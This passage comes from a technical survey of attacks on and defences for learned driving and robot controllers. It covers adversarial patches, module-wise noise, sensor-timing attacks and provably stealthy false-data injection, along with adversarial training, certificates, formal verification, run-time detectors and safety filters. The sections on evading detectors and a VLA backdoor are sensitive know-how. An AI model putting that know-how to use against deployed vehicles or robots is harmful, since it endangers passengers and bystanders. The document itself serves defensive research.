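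The agent counts as modular because engineers can read the lane mask, but its steering module is a network that maps an image to a steering angle, with the mask as an extra input. A lane detector followed by a PID controller would have no direct path from image to steering angle, so an attack would have to move the detected lane. The thesis did not include that design or a single end-to-end network, so it does not show how their safety compares with this pipeline's. It does show that a modular design can still be vulnerable if its last module is easy to attack. Dinashi also trained the steering module on attacked examples, which improved its driving under attack.

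### More tasks inside the network

End-to-end networks also differ from one another. *RobustE2E* (2024) compares UniAD with ST-P3, another network with jointly trained modules, on the nuScenes recordings. ST-P3 is simpler, with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. The tests used six white-box attacks, including the module-wise noise already tried on UniAD.

| Network | Planning error without an attack | Average planning error under attack | Increase |
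|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 1.72 m | 0.64 m |
| ST-P3 | 1.58 m | 2.88 m | 1.30 m |

UniAD's collision rate also rose less, by an average of 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.66 for ST-P3. *RobustE2E* attributes this to the number of tasks, arguing that one module can supply information that another has lost.

That is possible. The main measure of UniAD's tracking fell by 74% under attack, while its measure of lane mapping fell by only about 5%, so the planner may have kept using the map after the tracks became unreliable. But the two networks differ in much more than their number of tasks, and ST-P3 planned worse even on clean data. UniAD's final optimisation step may also explain part of the difference in collisions. A fair test would be to remove tasks from UniAD one by one and repeat the attacks.

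An experiment in the same benchmark casts some doubt on the value of the intermediate tasks. The researchers added noise at one point in UniAD at a time, designed to damage either a nearby task or the final plan. Noise aimed at a nearby task raised the error in predicted movements by 2.32 metres on average, compared with only 0.19 metres for noise aimed at the plan. Yet the noise aimed at the plan caused larger planning errors, so an engineer who watched only the predicted movements would have seen little wrong during the more harmful attack.

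Only ST-P3 was tested in a closed loop, using CARLA. A fixed noise pattern, calculated from the nuScenes recordings and added to the camera images, cut its average driving score from 88.2 to 29.5, and the car left its lane and hit other vehicles. UniAD has no comparable result, so its advantage has been shown only on recorded data.

A last test used a small physical car, the JetBot, in an area of about six square metres. Its network outputs a target coordinate, which other software converts into motor commands. Software inside the car made very faint changes to the camera image, which caused the car to veer left or right as the attacker chose. *RobustE2E* takes this as a sign that complete driving systems amplify a network's weaknesses. But the JetBot ran a much simpler network than UniAD or ST-P3, and the paper gives examples instead of a failure rate, so the network itself may have been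 the weak part.

### The network and the software after it

Among these experiments, Wong and colleagues' test of TCP gives the clearest evidence of a cause, because it switched off the rules and kept the network and the patches the same. TCP resisted steering patches because of these rules, which run after the network. The resistance is not specific to one architecture, since an engineer could add a similar rule to a modular car or to any end-to-end controller whose direction the rule can compare with a route.

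InterFuser's safety controller may likewise explain why it had fewer collisions than TransFuser in Sahu and colleagues' tests, though the two agents also have different networks. By contrast, the JetBot's software converted its network's output into commands without checking the direction against anything else, and the attacker could steer it.

Whether a PID controller helps depends on where the attack enters. The controller corrects the difference between the car's motion and the path it receives. If an attacker interferes with the steering command, the car leaves the path, the difference grows, and the controller steers back. If an attacker causes the camera network to produce a wrong path, the car follows that path accurately and the controller has no error to correct. PID control can therefore help against the freeway attack but still follow a false aim angle in NEAT. Neither result alone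 is enough to call a hybrid design robust.

Some differences do seem to come from the architecture. In Dinashi's pipeline, the steering module's direct access to the image gave the attacker a shorter route than the lane mask did. In the freeway tests, the two agents that received an explicit path or heading error were steadier under small disturbances than the one that received only images. UniAD's extra tasks may have limited its planning errors, though the evidence is weaker. All three differences concern what information reaches the part that steers, and by which route. None of these experiments isolated the effect of training the parts together rather than separately.

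An experiment could train one set of modules twice, once jointly and once separately, and run both versions with the same PID controller and rules. Repeating every attack with the rules switched off would show how much each network resists on its own. Testing a steering patch against Rails would be a simpler first step because its network's commands don't pass through a waypoint controller.

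## Training and certifying the network against attack

The rules that kept TCP in its lane did not make its network harder to fool. A developer can train the network on attacks, which often helps but does not guarantee that it will resist the next one. A developer can also try to prove that no attack below a certain size will do more than a certain amount of harm.

### Training on the worst perturbation

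Adversarial training alternates between attacking a network and repairing it. The developer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of (1/N)·Σ_i [ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ_i to each of N recorded inputs x_i, no larger than ε, that maximizes the loss L between the network's output and the correct answer y_i. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on these altered inputs. Finding the true worst change is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few gradient steps. The trained network then resists the changes that this search tends to find, but a better search may still find changes that defeat it.

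Training a network against attack is harder for a controller than for a classifier. A classifier has one loss, which measures whether the label is right, whereas a driving network with jointly trained modules has separate losses for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. Noise that ruins one task may hardly affect another. Some tasks also matter more than others, since only the planning output controls the car.

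The formula also treats each recorded image separately, so a search that examines one frame at a time will miss attacks that cause delayed harm. For example, a slight throttle error may be harmless at first but leave the car too close to the vehicle ahead three seconds later.

### Noise at every module

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, turned the module-wise noise attack of Wang and colleagues into a training method called MA²T. They applied it to UniAD and to VAD, a similar network that represents the road scene as sets of vectors. For UniAD, the method works as follows:

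1. Start from a network that has already learned to drive, because training from scratch would take too long. One pass through the data took a whole day, and UniAD received three.
2. Add noise to the camera images and to four internal connections between modules. Adjust all the noise in five steps to increase the sum of the losses, so that no part of it serves only one module.
3. Update the network's parameters to reduce the losses under this noise.
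4. Every 100 batches of data, change how much each module's loss counts.

The last step compares how quickly the modules are improving. For module j, let R_j be its latest loss divided by the one before, so a high value means slow progress. With R̄ and s as the mean and standard deviation of these ratios over M modules, the method computes

γ_j = exp((R_j − R̄)/s)

and updates the module's weight to

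W_j ← 0.2·W_j + 0.8·M·γ_j / Σ_k γ_k.

Weight shifts from modules that improve quickly to modules that lag behind. The reported weights hardly moved, with the planner's reaching 1.023 and the mapping module's falling to 0.981. The formula should produce much larger changes, because dividing by s enlarges even tiny differences between the ratios, so the software may not follow it exactly.

The table gives the average planning error, in metres, on nuScenes recordings under white-box attacks on the camera images. "Standard" is the average of four existing forms of adversarial training, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

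| Attack | UniAD: untrained | UniAD: standard | UniAD: MA²T | VAD: untrained | VAD: standard | VAD: MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

The training was worthwhile for UniAD, adding 0.20 metres of error on clean images but removing about 0.7 metres under the stronger attacks. The standard methods did better than MA²T against FGSM, the weakest attack in the table, contrary to the claim that MA²T consistently beats them.

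The case for training VAD against attack is weak. Training reduced VAD's planning error by at most 0.11 metres under the white-box attacks on the camera images, although Zhang and colleagues claim 0.58, and it increased the error on clean images by 0.35 metres. The trained VAD also planned better under FGSM and PGD than with no attack, which casts doubt on the clean figure. Training reduced the error more, by 0.54 metres, when noise was added at every module, but an attacker would need access to the running network to do this.

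An attacker who knows about the defence can do more damage. When Zhang and colleagues added noise at every module of UniAD, all of it designed to disrupt the plan, MA²T reduced the planning error by 3.49 metres, or 58%. That implies a remaining error of about 2.5 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

Their other experiments support the idea that some stages matter more than others. Of the five places where they added noise, the connection from tracking to motion prediction contributed most to the network's resistance. Freezing the tracking module's parameters during training made little difference, but freezing the planner's made the result much worse.

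In the CARLA simulator, the researchers added a fixed noise pattern to the camera images while the networks drove. UniAD's driving score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9, which left little to recover, and training with MA²T raised it to 38.9. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. After training it was 35.4 according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so MA²T recovered either most of the loss or about a tenth of it. The closed-loop results also omit the trained networks' scores without an attack, so they don't show how the defence affects ordinary driving.

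### Retraining a robot's image encoder

Xu and colleagues developed a cheaper defence against their own patch attack on robots, EDPA. They retrained only OpenVLA's image encoder and left its language model alone. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, the training minimises

½·‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½·‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images unchanged, so the rest of the model can still use it. The second trains the encoder to give a patched image the same output it would give without the patch. During training, the attack keeps improving its patch and restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder is trained on many different patterns.

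The table shows OpenVLA's average success over the four sets of LIBERO tasks. UPA and UADA are the earlier white-box patch attacks by Taowen Wang and colleagues.

| Patch | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

Random noise barely affects the retrained model, so the defence fixes its sensitivity to unfamiliar objects in view. The defence also helps against two attacks not used in training. But the robot still failed in about two-thirds of runs with an EDPA patch, and in 91% of those on the Long tasks. A longer task gives the patch more chances to cause a fatal error, although the Long tasks were also the hardest without a patch.

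Xu and colleagues do not state in their main text whether they computed new patches for the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who made a new patch would probably do better. They also acknowledge that a training patch sometimes covers an important object. The encoder then has to learn to represent an object that is hidden, which could harm its ordinary performance.

### Better under attack, worse without it

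Yuting Wu and colleagues adversarially retrained their end-to-end freeway agent while the camera-guided attack program disturbed its steering command, with an attack budget chosen at random between 0 and 1 for each drive. Because the agent's own commands affected the drives it learned from, this training accounted for errors that build up over time.

The retrained agent drove better under attack but worse without one, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to attacked drives. For example, an agent that has learned to expect a push on the steering may correct for one when there is none. Changing the ratio of attacked to normal drives made a large difference, but the researchers say this only eases the problem without fixing its cause. The trade-off is a problem for a real car because it would almost never be under attack.

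OpenVLA's clean performance fell much less, probably because its training penalised any change in how the encoder represented clean images. The freeway researchers protected normal driving by changing the structure of the network. A progressive neural network keeps the original network as one column and adds a second that can use what the first has learned. The first column handled normal driving and the second handled attacks. This agent did better under attack than the fine-tuned one, without losing its ability to drive normally.

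However, the second column has to learn from a known attack strategy. An attacker can keep the real strategy secret, or train a new attack program against the improved agent. The same group's 2025 paper still names overfitting and dependence on known attacks as the main limits of adversarial training.

### Guarantees from added noise

A certificate is a proof that an attack within a stated limit cannot do more than a stated amount of harm. For large networks, the usual method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the network's input. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy inputs are similar with and without the attack, so the network's behaviour cannot differ much on average.

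Earlier certificates for controllers used this kind of reasoning, or similar bounds, to cover one step at a time. They could show, for instance, that no allowed change to the current observation would change the current action. The whole drive is safe from the attack if this holds at every step, but if it fails at even one, the certificate guarantees almost nothing about the drive.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the total reward of an episode directly. Their example is the video game Pong, in which a wrong move matters when the ball is near the paddle and hardly matters when it is far away. The controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The attacker adds a change ε_t at each step t, subject to one budget for the whole episode:

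√(Σ_t ‖ε_t‖²) ≤ B.

The attacker can watch the game and save the budget for critical moments. This makes the proof harder than for a classifier, because each change may depend on the noise in earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show that the worst case over all possible environments is no worse than spending the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. That reduces the problem to a bell curve shifted sideways by B. If a certain outcome has probability p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

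Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If a smoothed controller reaches a required reward in 95% of episodes, the guaranteed rate under attack is 74% for an attack budget of σ and 36% for a budget of 2σ. The developer has to estimate the 95% rate from a finite number of trial episodes, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence and only for episodes like those in the trials.

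The bound covers any yes-or-no outcome of a finite episode, so an engineer could in principle use it to certify "no collision in the next 30 seconds". That would be better than certifying a total reward, since a car may earn a high reward for most of a drive and then crash. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, another Atari game and two classic control problems. On Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents achieved under attack. These guarantees are useful, but the tasks are far simpler than driving from a camera.

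In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) offer guarantees for both an agent's actions and its total reward. One method certifies that the agent's actions along a particular run stay the same when an attacker makes bounded changes to its observations. Others give a lower limit on total reward over a finite run. They used these methods to compare agents hardened by adversarial training on two Atari games, pole balancing and a highway-driving task. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed calculating the lower limit on average reward directly by optimisation, whereas Kumar and colleagues had calculated it from the probabilities of passing different reward thresholds.

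### Why a patch or a blur falls outside

These certificates cover only changes to the observations whose total size is below a limit, and a visible patch far exceeds that limit. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255 is invisible and gives a change of size 1.5. A patch that covers 5% of the image and typically changes values by 0.5 gives a change of size about 43. If the patch stays in view for 100 frames, the total size is about 430.

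To guarantee the 74% rate in the earlier example, the controller would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 430. No controller could drive with that much noise, since a standard deviation of 1 already hides most of the picture. The certificate remains correct, but only for perturbations many times smaller than those a patch causes.

A blurred camera has the same problem. The acoustic blur in *AD2* affects the whole image, so if it typically changes values by 0.1, its size is about 39 in every frame. A researcher could instead try to prove a guarantee for blur up to a given strength, but that proof would not cover patches. These certificates also don't cover interference with the steering command, because they assume the attacker changes only what the controller observes.

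Adversarial training has a similar but less absolute gap, because some resistance carries over to changes that the training did not include. Zhang and colleagues found that MA²T reduced UniAD's average planning error by 0.15 metres under six kinds of ordinary image damage, including snow, frost and low contrast but not blur.

### Proofs about the whole loop

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a system can never reach an unsafe state. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, the sign is at m, and the car can accelerate at up to A and brake at b. The controller chooses again at most τ seconds later. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

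2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aτ² + 2τv).

The condition ensures that the car can still stop in time after accelerating until its next decision. At 16 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.05 seconds, the car needs 26.7 metres. Its present stopping distance is 25.6 metres, and the rest allows for accelerating until the next decision. A computer-checked proof then shows that, if the car starts with enough room to stop, it never passes the sign, however long it drives.

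This guarantee is much stronger than one about average reward over a finite episode. It also needs no limit on pixel changes, because the model contains no pixels. But Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind such proofs that often fail for a learned controller:

- **The system knows the relevant facts about the world.** The proof takes the sign's position m as given, at least within some error. A real car has to work it out from camera or lidar data. If a patch hides the sign, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the car's situation.
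- **The designer knows how everyone will act.** The model must include every action that the controlled car and other road users might take. It may leave their choices open, but it must not omit any.
- **The model of motion is accurate enough.** On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 42.7 metres to stop. A rule based on 5 m/s² would let it accelerate when stopping is already impossible.

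To deal with the first assumption, Fulton and colleagues built FOSSIL, which finds safety-relevant objects in an image by comparing it with stored templates. A monitor uses the objects' positions to rule out unsafe actions, and an end-to-end network learns to choose among the rest. In tests on the Atari game Road Runner, the network could still learn to collect bird seed, which affects the score but not safety. But FOSSIL does not guarantee that the template matching is correct, so an attacker who causes matching errors also gives the monitor wrong positions.

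A second version, FOSSIL⁺, learned how its actions affected the game and used this to build its own safety limits, which were better than the ones the researchers had written in advance. This begins to address the assumption about motion, but the researchers call the experiments exploratory.

They also describe a gap between two sets of tools. Tools for cyber-physical systems can prove properties of a system's behaviour over time, typically for models with 10 to 15 equations of motion. Tools for image networks can handle thousands of pixels but consider each image separately. Neither set could readily prove, for example, that a network will keep track of a car that passes behind a lorry.

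Researchers have since verified many small neural controllers together with the systems they control. One approach, reachability analysis, starts with a set S₀ of possible states and calculates a set S₁ that contains every state the system could reach after one update, under any command the network might output. It repeats this for S₂, S₃ and so on. If no set up to Sₙ contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for n updates from any state in S₀, under every disturbance in the model. The sets usually include states the system could never reach, and this excess tends to grow with each update, so a long drive is harder to verify than a short one.

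A camera-driven car would also need a description of every image that each state could produce, including images with a patch or a blur. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verifying selected components and the interfaces between them, wherever engineers can state precisely what correct behaviour means, rather than a whole foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose network on which VLAs build. In a hybrid design, that could include the waypoint controller and the rule that compares its direction with the route, but a network that maps pixels directly to commands has few such components.

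## Detecting an attack while the system runs

An attack that gets past a hardened network may still leave traces in the sensor data, the car's motion or its commands. A run-time detector looks for these traces and raises an alarm so the car can switch to a backup controller or stop. The alarm has to come early enough to prevent a crash, and false alarms have to be rare enough that responding to every alarm is practical.

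### Checking measurements against physics

A car can't jump sideways, and its position a twentieth of a second from now follows closely from its present position, speed and steering angle. In physics-based detection, a model of the vehicle predicts the next measurement ŷ, the sensor delivers the real one, y, and the detector averages the squared difference over the last W updates:

r = (1/W)·Σ |y_i − ŷ_i|².

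If r exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm. Yuting Wu and colleagues explain that developers usually choose a window long enough to cover the longest single manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and base the threshold on the largest errors the model makes when there is no attack.

The threshold also determines how much false data will pass. If τ is 0.04 and the measurement is a position in metres, a constant deviation of 0.2 metres adds 0.2² = 0.04 at every update and never triggers the alarm. Lowering τ to 0.01 would halve the tolerated deviation. But if the model's ordinary squared errors also average about 0.01, the alarm would keep going off in normal driving.

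A longer window lets an attacker falsify a single measurement by a larger amount, and it also delays the alarm. With a window of 20 updates, or one second of driving, the squared errors can add up to 0.8 before the alarm goes off, so an attacker could falsify one measurement by 0.89 metres. With 100 updates, the attacker could falsify it by two metres. A sudden, lasting deviation of 0.3 metres triggers the alarm after 0.45 seconds with the short window and 2.25 seconds with the long one. The successful steering attacks in the freeway tests took about a second to cause a collision, so a delay of 2.25 seconds would be too long.

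Developers must also decide where each prediction starts. If the model adds the distance travelled to the previous measured position, an attacker can shift the position by another 0.2 metres at every update, or four metres a second. If the model instead starts from a trusted position and relies on wheel speed and steering angle from then on, its errors build up, so the threshold has to be higher.

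Normal behaviour also changes over time, for example as tyres wear. This is called concept drift, and a detector can adapt to it by learning from recent data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) analysed 65 papers on such detectors and found that most adapted either their data processing or their model, but rarely both. However, an attacker who increases the false data slowly enough may teach an adaptive detector to accept it.

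### The cost of false alarms

At 20 frames a second, a detector checks 72,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean frames, it raises about 72 false alarms an hour. Attacks are rare, so almost every alarm would be false, and a car that braked for each one would be dangerous. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one clean frame in 72 million.

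A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring three flagged frames in a row, which delays detection by a tenth of a second. If the errors were independent, the 0.1% detector would raise a false alarm about once in 14,000 hours. In practice, low sun that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next frame too. The rule would also miss an attack that targets only every eleventh frame, which was enough to cause collisions in the tests on TransFuser.

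### What an end-to-end controller leaves to check

Many earlier detectors need bounding boxes or classification scores. Shahriar and colleagues describe one, PercepGuard, that checks whether each tracked object's motion fits its label. Sahu and colleagues object that end-to-end pipelines do not provide such outputs, which is true of a network that maps pixels directly to commands.

A detector can still use the car's motion sensors to check whether the car moves as commanded. This helps detect interference with the steering signal if the detector receives the command before the attacker alters it. It doesn't help detect a patch that makes the network steer left, because the car then turns left as commanded.

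To catch such an attack, a detector has to examine something else, such as the input images or the network's internal activations. Checking the images works with any controller but doesn't show which oddities affect the driving. Comparing activations with those on clean data might expose a backdoor like BadVLA's, which gives triggered images very different internal features, but this requires access to the network and a good record of normal activations.

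A detector can also monitor the commands, though a smooth wrong turn is harder to notice than abrupt steering. The Virginia Tech dissertation *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes CANShield, which searches the messages on a car's internal network for forged signal values. A detector like this could reveal a forged command, but not one that the learned controller computed from a false image.

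The remaining option is to run a second perception network alongside the controller. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) did this in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* for a simulated pendulum with an end-to-end controller. A separate network estimated the pendulum's angle from the same camera images, and a standard physics-based detector checked the estimate. A car could use the same arrangement to estimate its position in the lane or detect nearby vehicles. But the extra network needs computing power, and a false image may cause the same error in both networks.

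### Consistency between cameras

AD², the detector from Sahu and colleagues' paper of the same name, checks the input images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views. A small convolutional network reduces each frame to 64 numbers. One Transformer layer then compares the frames across cameras, and another compares them across time. The detector labels the current frames as clean or as one of the three attacks from the paper's driving tests: acoustic blur, ghost objects or electromagnetic interference.

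The researchers recorded images in the CARLA simulator while TransFuser drove, then added the attacks to those images. They trained the detector on one route and tested it on another, with 1,780 clean examples and 890 of each attack. The table shows how often each detector gave the correct label. The last column converts each detector's errors on clean images into false alarms at 20 frames a second.

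| Detector | Clean | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus measure | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12.0% | 7,300 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 71,500 |
| CyberDet | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 1,800 |
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

CyberDet, an earlier neural detector, labelled 98.1% of all examples correctly but would still raise a false alarm every two seconds. AD² made no errors, but 1,780 clean examples are too few to establish a very low error rate. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.17%, which would mean around 120 false alarms an hour.

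AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet, and needs only one earlier frame. It could therefore raise an alarm before the controller's next update, 50 milliseconds later. However, the researchers tested it on recorded images and did not let it intervene in a drive.

The perfect score also depends on training with examples of the same three attacks. Kernel PCA, a statistical method for finding images that differ from clean ones, could separate only the blurred images. It labelled nearly all the others as interference, so its 100% score for interference doesn't show that it can recognise that attack. A new kind of attack might therefore get past AD². A printed patch is a particular worry because it is a real object and would look consistent across overlapping cameras and successive frames.

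Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. They argue that an attacker who did know would need very precise sound or radio patterns, which background noise would disrupt. This argument is reasonable for the blur and interference results but much weaker for the ghost objects, because that attacker alters the pixels digitally and could use a copy of the detector to adjust them.

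### Noise left in the input

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Noise Speak*, present NoiSec, a detector designed to catch both adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers, in several types of data. Instead of judging the whole input, it isolates the noise and looks for signs of an attack there. In simplified form, if x̂ is an estimate of the input without noise, the detector examines

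n = x − x̂.

A faint perturbation is hard to find in a photograph of a busy street because the street accounts for most of the variation between pixels. Once the detector removes the street, the perturbation makes up a much larger share of what is left. The same applies to a backdoor triggered by a faint pixel pattern. The method is less promising for a backdoor triggered by a red mug or two passing cars, since these are part of the scene and a good estimate x̂ would include them.

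Detectors of this kind also need a description of harmless noise. Camera noise changes with darkness, rain and temperature, so a description that is too narrow will cause false alarms at night. An attacker who knows the description can search for a perturbation that fits it and still changes the command, so the detector restricts the attacker but may not stop the attack. In a demanding test of NoiSec on a car, the attacker would optimise jointly against the controller and the detector, and the testers would report false alarms per hour of driving in varied weather.

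### Data from the wrong moment

The DejaVu attack pairs a camera image with an old lidar scan. Checks based on physics or noise may miss it because every measurement in the scan is genuine, so a detector has to check whether the two sensors recorded the same moment.

Shahriar and colleagues tested such a detector in their DejaVu study. It converts camera and lidar data into comparable lists of numbers and calculates how similar each of the last three images is to each of the last three scans. These nine values follow a regular pattern when the timing is correct. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal examples and flags patterns outside that boundary. It trains only on clean data, so unlike AD², it needs no attack examples.

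The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For constant timing errors, AUROC was 0.968 on the KITTI recordings and 0.985 on nuScenes. For errors that varied at random, it fell to 0.918 and 0.881 respectively, because the data sometimes lined up correctly. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose irregular delays, and the researchers warn that the detector may fail against attacks that adapt to it.

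Aion, which *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* introduces, also compares the sensors over time. It first learns representations in which camera and lidar data from the same moment are similar and change smoothly from one moment to the next. It then uses dynamic time warping, a method for matching two sequences when one may run late. If d(i, j) is the difference between image i and scan j, the cost of the best match up to that pair is

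D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ].

When the timing is correct, image 5 matches scan 5 best. If it matches scan 3 best instead, the lidar data are probably misaligned, and the score rises.

On KITTI and nuScenes, Aion's average AUROC was 0.949 for attacks on only the camera, 0.950 for attacks on only the lidar, and 0.920 across most attacks on both. These averages include no separate figure for an attacker who shapes the delays to keep Aion's score low. Aion may be weak against an equal delay in both sensors, because they stay consistent with each other. Checking both against the car's motion sensors, which Shahriar and colleagues suggest for timing attacks in general, could help.

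An AUROC of 0.95 may also be less useful on the road than it sounds. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked examples form two bell curves of equal width. If the developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of clean examples, it will catch only about 22% of attacked ones. The detector has many chances to catch a long attack, but a short one may end before it is caught. Aion's reported false-positive rates are low, but a driving test would need to measure how many alarms occur per hour and how soon the first correct one comes.

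Signed timestamps and message counters would address the cause more directly, because the attacker has to falsify a time or resend an old message. They would not help if the attacker controlled the sensor's computer and could use it to sign a false time.

### Attacks that no detector can find

A better detector would catch some of the attacks that these miss. But Khazraei and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can push a system into an unsafe state while leaving almost no evidence for a detector to find, whatever method it uses. Their proof covers both modular and end-to-end controllers.

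They call an attack ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector and at every moment,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + ε.

If ε is 0.01, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can detect the attack at most 1.1% of the time. The definition covers the whole history of measurements, so waiting longer does not raise this limit.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a system's deviation x from its target grows by 10% per update without control, and the controller subtracts 0.9 times the measured deviation m:

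x_{t+1} = 1.1·x_t − 0.9·m_t.

With honest measurements, m = x and the deviation shrinks to a fifth of its value at each update. If the attacker instead reports m = x − s, where s starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per update, the equation gives m_{t+1} = 0.2·m_t, exactly as in normal operation. The detector receives only m, which soon returns to zero, while the true deviation exceeds 1 after 73 updates. The only trace in m is the initial jump of 0.001, which the controller removes like any small disturbance.

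The theorem requires that a small deviation in the plant can grow without limit when there is no control, as when a pendulum falls over, and that the controller returns the system to its target. Correcting errors faster can make the attack harder to detect, because its initial trace disappears sooner.

The attacker must know the plant's equations of motion and be able to replace the camera images, and usually other measurements too, with false ones that agree with each other. If the attacker also has an accurate estimate of the plant's true state, ε can be very close to zero. Without that estimate, the attacker generally must accept either a smaller effect or a higher risk of detection. For a plant with linear equations, like the one in the example, the attacker does not need this estimate.

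In the pendulum simulation, the attack drove the rod into an unsafe position while the detector's error stayed at its normal level, even when the attacker had no estimate of the true state. Khazraei and colleagues also modelled a lane-keeping car travelling at 25 m/s, with typical heading-sensor noise of 0.01 radians. A car drifts off course more slowly than a pendulum falls, but an undetected heading error of 0.01 radians would still move it a metre sideways in four seconds.

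These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails to meet them may still be vulnerable. The proof also shows that suitable false images exist, but not how to produce them in time. Khazraei and colleagues expect an attacker would have to insert the images digitally, for instance through altered camera firmware, since physical interference may not be precise enough. Cruder attacks are easier to catch. Khazraei and colleagues cite a detector that easily found the black lines Boloor and colleagues painted on a simulated road.

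The argument also fails if the detector has a measurement that is accurate enough and that the attacker cannot falsify. In the car example, a trustworthy position measurement accurate to a few centimetres would reveal the sideways drift within a second. Against an attacker this capable, protecting one such sensor would probably be more useful than improving the detector's statistics.

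## Limiting unsafe commands and recovering control

A hardened network can still fail and a detector can miss an attack, so some defences allow for any output from the learned controller. They check each command before it reaches the actuators, or take control away from the network after an alarm. They do not depend on how the network produced its command, so the same methods suit cars, drones and industrial plants. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) points out that such a defence can supervise any unverified controller, learned or not.

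### Safety filters

A safety filter, or shield, takes the network's proposed command u_net and predicts the state f(x, u_net) that would follow from the present state x. If the predicted state lies in a safe set C, the filter passes the command. Otherwise it substitutes another one. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses a filter that makes the smallest possible change:

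u = argmin ‖u_net − u‖, with u in U_s(x),

where U_s(x) contains the commands that preserve safety in state x. Other filters hand control to a backup controller, which is usually simple enough for engineers to verify. The satellite-route rules that overruled a misled network in CARLA were a crude relative of these filters.

The safe set C must exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall at 16 m/s has not crashed, but no command can prevent a crash. Every state in C therefore needs at least one available command that leads to another state in C, a property called invariance. If the car starts in C and the filter has an accurate state estimate and model, the car stays in C whatever command the network proposes.

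Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 16 m/s and can brake at b = 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / (2b) = 256 / 12 ≈ 21.3 metres.

Like Fulton and colleagues' stop-sign rule, the filter must also allow for the distance the car travels before the filter's next decision, 0.05 seconds later. It can let the car hold its speed only if the gap is at least 22.1 metres, and accelerate at 2 m/s² only if it is at least 22.4 metres. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, both minimum gaps would increase by about 3.2 metres.

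At a gap of 22.3 metres, the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². A filter that makes the smallest necessary change would reduce this to about 1.2 m/s², while a backup controller might brake fully. The smallest change interferes less at first, but the car needs almost full braking one update later.

A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, use the standard condition

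h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t), with γ between 0 and 1.

For the car, h could be the gap minus the stopping distance. With γ = 0.1, the car may use at most a tenth of this margin per update. At a steady 16 m/s, it uses 0.8 metres per update, so the filter starts to slow the car when the margin falls below 8 metres, at a gap of 29.3 metres. The braking is smoother, but the filter overrules the network more often.

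### Independent sensing

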